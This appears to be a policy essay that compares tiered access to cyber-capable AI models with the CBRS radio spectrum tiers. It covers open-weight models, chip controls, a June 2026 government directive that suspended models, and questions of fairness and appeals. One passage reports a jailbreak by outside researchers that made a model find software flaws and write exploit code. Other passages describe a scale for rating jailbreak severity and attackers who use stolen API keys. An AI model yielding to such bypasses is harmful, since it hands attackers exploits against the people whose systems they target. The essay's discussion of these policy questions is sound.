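A penetration tester who follows the rules may wait weeks for approval, while a criminal can download GLM-5.3 in an afternoon. OpenAI acknowledged in February that restrictions had created friction for people working in good faith, and it expected capable open-weight models soon. Hugging Face had the same problem during the July break-in and had to use an open Chinese model instead.

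The objection is right about tasks that open-weight models already do well. If anyone can get a working exploit from GLM-5.3, a refusal from Claude prevents little harm and still slows defenders down. But many attackers steal API keys, buy access from unauthorized resellers and return after bans to keep using the restricted companies' models, although they could run an open-weight model instead. The closed models are probably better or more convenient for them, and investigators have a chance to notice attackers who use those models.

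Developers could therefore adjust their tiers as open-weight models improve. Every few months, they could test the best open-weight model and relax safeguards on tasks it performs reliably and cheaply, while keeping them on tasks it cannot do. CBRS regulators made a similar adjustment in 2024, when they relaxed assumptions that had proved too cautious. However, a closed model might do the same task faster or for less skilled users, so developers would have to compare how much each model helps, as well as whether it can do the task. The case for keeping restrictions longer is stronger in biology, where a mistake could be irreversible and test results are a weaker guide to real laboratory work.

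### Computer chips as certified equipment

Large AI models need specialized chips, which are physical goods that governments can track and place under export controls. Chips might therefore serve as a control point for AI, as certified radios do for CBRS. The idea has some basis for the largest models. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at four bits each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, which is roughly the memory of five of Nvidia's GB300-generation chips and more than any ordinary laptop has.

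But a hacker can rent such chips by the hour. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes identity checks that depend on a threshold, and a threshold low enough to cover the $1,000 Firefox attack would also cover many students and small businesses. Some attacks would cost even less. AISI estimated that one long attempt at The Last Ones cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' prices, compared with about $85 for the Claude models it tested.

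Identifying the customer would not reveal how the chips would be used either. A CBRS radio does one job and needs authorization from a SAS to do it, whereas the same AI chip can be used to forecast the weather, write an exploit or repair the flaw. To work like a certified radio, the chip would have to identify the model it was running and block any that lacked a permit. Even if manufacturers could build this check into new chips, those already in use would lack it, and a determined owner of a new chip would have years to look for a way around it.

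Hardware control has a better chance of slowing the training of new models, which takes far more computing than running them. Export controls that slowed training could lengthen the lag and give defenders more time. But some chips also get past these controls. The Decoder reports that the White House adviser who accused Moonshot of distillation also alleged that the company had access to GB300 chips, which are under US export controls.

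A DNA synthesis machine may be the closest match to a certified radio. It has a narrow purpose, and its product is a physical sample that someone can test. A manufacturer could make the machine check each sequence against a database before printing it, much as a base station checks in with a SAS. This check would work whichever AI model had designed the sequence, including an open-weight one, but it would do nothing about hacking, which requires only an ordinary computer.

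## Who assigns the tiers and who can change them

Someone has to decide who may use the AI models that companies keep on their own servers, though nobody can rank the users of an open-weight model. Premise 6 is that some institution has the authority to set and enforce the ranks. Federal law gives the FCC and NTIA that authority over the CBRS band. AI developers set their own ranks, and in June 2026 the US government overrode two of them, in one case using export-control powers.

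### The division of powers in CBRS

The FCC writes the band's rules after publishing proposals and inviting comments. It has no authority over the Navy's radars, so it works out their protection with NTIA and the Defense Department. The rule on incumbents, which FindLaw reproduces, requires NTIA to tell the FCC in writing when its list of protected radar sites changes, and the FCC adds or modifies the protected zones. Federal users must coordinate with the FCC before a planned operation that needs extra protection. The SASs then receive the new restriction and its expiration date and time.

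SAS operators carry out these decisions, but they can't raise a customer's rank or waive their own duties. An FCC document from July 2026 describes a new request from Federated Wireless for a temporary waiver of its duty to detect radar signals.

| Decision | CBRS | AI access programs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules for each tier | FCC, after public comment | Each developer |
| Speaking for the protected party | NTIA and the Defense Department | No fixed representative |
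| Admitting users | Auction for PALs, certified equipment for GAA | Each developer, with the US government for Anthropic's top tier |
| Running the system | Competing SAS operators | The same developer |
| Changing the tiers | FCC, after public comment | The developer |

### Why the FCC could auction the middle tier

The FCC sold the Priority Access Licenses (PALs) in an auction that ended in August 2020. It offered seven licenses in each of 3,233 counties and similar areas, or 22,631 in total. The 228 winning bidders bought 20,625 of them, about 91%, for $4.59 billion. Verizon spent the most, nearly $1.9 billion for 557 licenses, or about $3.4 million each. Dish paid $913 million for 5,492 licenses, or about $166,000 each. Licenses in big cities cost far more because they can serve more customers. Bidding set the prices, so the FCC did not have to estimate the licenses' value itself.

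Weiss, Lehr and colleagues, in *Socio-Technical considerations for Spectrum Access System (SAS) design*, use a classification by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom that helps explain why this worked. It sorts goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and by how easy it is to keep people out. Spectrum resembles a fishery on both counts, because each transmission adds noise for everyone else and anyone with a cheap radio can transmit. Strict certification and enforcement make it easier to keep people out, which allows a government to sell licenses.

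A model on a company's server has roughly the opposite properties. The company can easily refuse a customer, and one customer's requests take little away from another's, so there is little to auction when the company has plenty of spare capacity. Ostrom called goods with these properties *toll goods*, and Weiss and colleagues give movie theaters as an example.

An auction could still be useful if a developer were short of computing power, but a high bid is no evidence of good intentions, so the developer would have to vet the bidders first.

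### The developers' discretion

Developers decide for themselves whom to trust. Anthropic reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. It can also redraw the tiers, as it did on October 6, 2026, when it replaced a single level of special access with the current three without needing a regulator's permission.

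Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they are authorized to test critical systems and must explain what work they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic says it reviews these applications in collaboration with the US government, but its rules don't specify who makes the final decision if the two disagree.

### The June 2026 restrictions

Government involvement began with voluntary testing. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to let CAISI, the federal testing center, examine their models before release, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026).

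President Trump's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), tells agencies to create a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to designate "covered frontier models". The government's voluntary 30-day head start applies to these models, and developers could also work with officials to choose which partners get access next. The order says that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing of new models. It gave the agencies 60 days to design the arrangement.

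On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Three days later, a Commerce Department directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern behind it. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, describes the directive as the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind.

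The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. If so, the bypass added little to what an attacker could already do.

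Anthropic was defending its own product, but it had some outside support. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and said almost nobody in the security industry thought the action had a factual basis. The government might have had other evidence, but it didn't publish any that would let outsiders judge.

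The restrictions eased on June 26. Fortune (2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. This order makes some sense under trusted access, because a vetted user with a more dangerous model may pose less risk than the whole public with a safer one.

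On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers at the government's request. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had shared the participants' names with the government. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the government approved access customer by customer. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, described the arrangement as "No law. No process. No oversight."

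Commerce lifted its controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then it had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted ordinary coding more often. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the most important lesson was that the government had no set process for approving advanced models.

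### Federal commitments since August

The agencies finished their testing framework by the August deadline, but kept it confidential. Stanciuc stresses that developers can decline to take part.

In September, six companies signed a broader agreement with the president. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving it legal force. The accord had no dates until the White House published them in December.

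| Deadline | What Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

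*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The commitments cover how companies control their own models, but not who should get access to a restricted model or how a rejected applicant could complain.

### The president's power over CBRS

Section 606 of the Communications Act lets the president shut down transmitters, and it is the federal power over CBRS that most resembles the June directive. In some ways it is more drastic, since an order could close the whole band. But Congress wrote it for radio, and the president must normally first proclaim a war, a threat of war or another national emergency. The FCC has also set out in advance, in its rules, what SAS operators must do when an order arrives.

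The Commerce Department used its power to restrict foreigners' access to technology, and American customers lost Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreign users. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions under it from the usual federal requirements for public comment and court review. That makes the Act a poor basis for deciding which hospitals can use a security tool, though the exemption may suit decisions about shipments of missile parts.

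Section 606 also does little to restrain the president, who judges what counts as an emergency, but everyone in the band can at least know about the power before they invest. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe AI models, but wants a law that makes the process transparent and bases decisions on technical facts. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would create a legal power to shut models down, but not a procedure for deciding who may use them.

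### The dispute over the CBRS band

The CBRS tiers have a firm legal basis, but companies using the band still disagree about who should have priority. AT&T and some other mobile carriers would prefer exclusive licenses at higher power. In a January 2026 opinion piece, *CBRS Shared Spectrum Critical for U.S. Wireless Innovation*, Bubley says AT&T has suggested moving CBRS to other frequencies and auctioning the current ones. To do this, the government would have to cancel licenses that companies bought in 2020 for renewable ten-year terms, probably after long lawsuits, and would also have to deal with the Navy's radars.

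Bubley thinks the FCC is more likely to auction part of the band or raise the power limits. Broadband Breakfast (2026) reports that a 2025 law requires the government to auction 800 MHz of spectrum and does not exempt CBRS. The FCC also asked in 2024 whether to allow higher power, and that proceeding was still open in May.

Carriers argue that low power limits the band's usefulness for mobile service, and a stronger signal does cover more ground from each tower. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *CBRS Proponents Reiterate Opposition to Higher Power*, Clegg warned that higher power would enlarge the areas around licensees and radars where General Authorized Access (GAA) users could lose their channels. It would also cause more interference between neighboring channels, which SASs cannot manage. The GAA tier would keep its legal rank but might lose much of its usable spectrum.

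Two senators from different parties, Lujan and Fischer (2026), asked the FCC in March to keep the present tiers and power levels. *The Indispensable Spectrum*, published in October by the think tank New America, defends the lowest tier. Users have also invested heavily in the band. Keller and Heckman reported more than 440,000 base stations in May 2026, and the Technology Policy Institute's *CBRS in 2026* gives examples of users ranging from a small Texas school district to a Marine Corps logistics base. Users would resist any reform that made their equipment less useful.

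The number of base stations isn't enough to judge whether the tiers are a good use of the band, because a small indoor station counts the same as one that serves a whole valley. An adviser to the FCC's chairman questioned that measure in February and asked for a better one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Carr Advisor Wants More Study on CBRS Usage*.

On July 22, the FCC (2026) adopted rules to auction 160 MHz between 3.98 and 4.14 GHz by July 2027. Together with spectrum it has already auctioned, this will give carriers a licensed band that starts where CBRS ends. The auction may reduce the pressure on CBRS by giving carriers the kind of spectrum they prefer, but it provides only a fifth of the 800 MHz the law requires.

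ITIF's *Sharing Without Daring* proposes a compromise for other bands, in which the FCC would auction "super-priority" licenses with rights like the Navy's in CBRS. License holders could transmit at full power and displace everyone else, while lower tiers used whatever was left. ITIF suggests trying this between 12.7 and 13.25 GHz, where few existing users need protection. The Navy would keep its place in the CBRS band.

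ITIF also notes that users with weak legal rights can gain strong political influence. Wi-Fi users have no right to protection from interference, yet they have delayed new services that might disrupt Wi-Fi. Airlines delayed the use of licensed 5G spectrum because some aircraft equipment picked up signals from outside its own band. GAA users may be gaining the same kind of protection, even though their tier entitles them to very little, because displacing them would cut off schools and rural internet customers.

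### Early members of AI programs

An AI access program could also favor those who joined first, and large companies have a head start. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners are helping Anthropic write a common scale for jailbreak severity. The draft scores each jailbreak on how much ability it gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use in an attack, and how easy it is to find.

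A common scale would be useful, since the June dispute was partly about whether a minor bypass justified shutting down a model. But if governments adopted the scale, smaller developers would have to meet a standard that their largest competitors helped write. Anthropic has invited other companies to join the work.

Amazon, which played a part in the June events, is both a supplier to Anthropic and a competitor. It provides Anthropic with computing power, belongs to Glasswing, sells its own AI models and employed the researchers whose report led to the directive. There is no public evidence that Amazon wanted the shutdown, and it later helped Anthropic review the findings. Still, a coordinator would need rules for handling one company's complaint about another when the company complaining might benefit.

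The admission criteria may also reinforce existing ranks. Public credits for finding software flaws help a testing firm qualify for Red Team Access, and firms that already have a powerful model will collect more of these credits than firms still waiting for one. Anthropic's alternative route for smaller firms requires a year in business and proof of recent work, so it should help established small firms but not new ones.

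The government's role raises similar concerns. In September, more than two dozen groups asked the president to publish the testing framework. They ranged from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity and included New America's Open Technology Institute. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warns that sharing the framework only with the largest developers could entrench them and disadvantage smaller and open-source developers.

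The companies reply that they want broad access. OpenAI called the June preview a short-term step and said such a process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". Anthropic wants rules that apply equally to all leading developers, and sets no default limit on the number of users in Defense Access. The executive order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including advanced models where appropriate.

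This reply is fairly convincing for ordinary defensive work but weaker for the higher tiers, where places are limited, reviews are slow and the advantage over competitors is greatest. Membership that expired after a year or two would help, provided existing members and new applicants had to meet the same criteria.

An AI customer's tier is easier to change than that of a Priority Access License (PAL) holder. PAL holders paid billions of dollars for rights they can defend in court, which makes the CBRS tiers hard to reform. Anthropic can remove a customer at short notice, so early customers can't block a better arrangement in the same way. However, a company with that power can also remove a customer unfairly.

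### What a fair procedure would need

A user who has to rely on a program needs to know the criteria for admission and how long a decision will take. If the answer is no, the user also needs the reasons and a chance to appeal to someone who didn't make the decision.

| | CBRS | Anthropic's program | Federal role in AI access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Yes | Yes, for each tier | None for choosing trusted partners |
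| Time for a decision | Five minutes to clear a channel, often years to change a rule | Targets of two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, none for Specialized Access | No published deadline for approving a customer |
| Reasons | FCC orders explain the decision | Not promised | No specific reasons in the June directive |
| Appeal | To the FCC and then the courts | Reapply after seven days | The executive order creates no right enforceable in court |

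Anthropic does best on criteria, because applicants can see what documents to prepare. Those who apply for a higher tier can use a lower one during the review if they qualify for it. Reapplying after a week helps if a document was missing, but not if the applicant thinks the reviewers misunderstood the evidence. OpenAI's handling of its Daybreak verification error had the same weakness, because people who lost access had to go through the process again.

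In CBRS, a GAA user who loses a channel to radar gets no hearing and has little need for one. The user agreed to this risk, the loss doesn't imply wrongdoing, and the user can return to the channel when the ship leaves. When an AI company suspends a security firm for suspected abuse, the firm may lose its clients and its reputation, so it has a much stronger claim to an explanation.

Full explanations could help attackers. A spy who was told exactly which requests had raised suspicion could avoid them with the next account. A reasonable compromise would be to give the user a general reason, such as "unverified target" or "possible stolen credentials", and let an independent reviewer see the whole file.

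An AI access coordinator would make appeals more important because its mistakes would apply everywhere. It would also make them easier to organize because a single panel could serve every developer. Congress would probably have to create a right to appeal against the government, which the executive order expressly does not provide.

### Users and providers in several countries

The FCC's tiers apply only within the United States. The Washington Examiner's *Don’t let big carriers wreck America’s most innovative spectrum band*, an opinion piece against higher power, describes Amplex, an internet provider that uses CBRS near Canada. Canadian stations up to 200 km away transmit at high power on the same frequencies, and the interference has repeatedly cut off half or more of the customers on affected base stations. The author had a reason to choose a bad case, but the example shows that even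 a correctly registered station has little protection against a transmitter operating under another country's rules.

Border conflicts affect only some CBRS users, whereas AI companies have foreign customers everywhere. Kahn (2026) reports that the June directive covered foreigners living in the United States as well as those abroad. To comply without shutting down, Anthropic would have needed to know the citizenship of every user, including each employee of a business customer. Its current checks would not be enough even for security professionals, because individuals can prove their identity with a driver's license, which usually doesn't show citizenship.

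When Anthropic restored Mythos 5 in June, it began with US organizations, and its international Glasswing partners had to wait. The delay also made Americans less secure, because they use software that people in other countries maintain. If a German developer can't find a flaw in time, it is as dangerous to an Ohio hospital that uses the software as to a German one.

To apply for Specialized Access, a Norwegian grid operator would have to describe its planned tests of critical systems to a company that reviews every application with the US government. Norway might not mind, since it is a US ally, but other countries would. They might also want to decide for themselves which of their power companies most need the model.

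Radio regulation offers a partial solution. Countries agree through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) on common definitions and the broad uses of each frequency band. Each country then licenses its own users and negotiates with its neighbors over frequency use near their borders. For AI, each government could vet its own hospitals, utilities and testing firms against a shared standard, and developers in other countries could accept its decisions. Developers would still decide which capabilities to offer, and they could stop accepting decisions from a country that vouched for careless or dishonest users.

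Such an agreement would be easiest among allies and for defensive work. A government could vouch for its hacking unit as a defensive team, and a developer in another country would be unlikely to find out. Governments would also disagree about priority, since each might put its own security agencies first.
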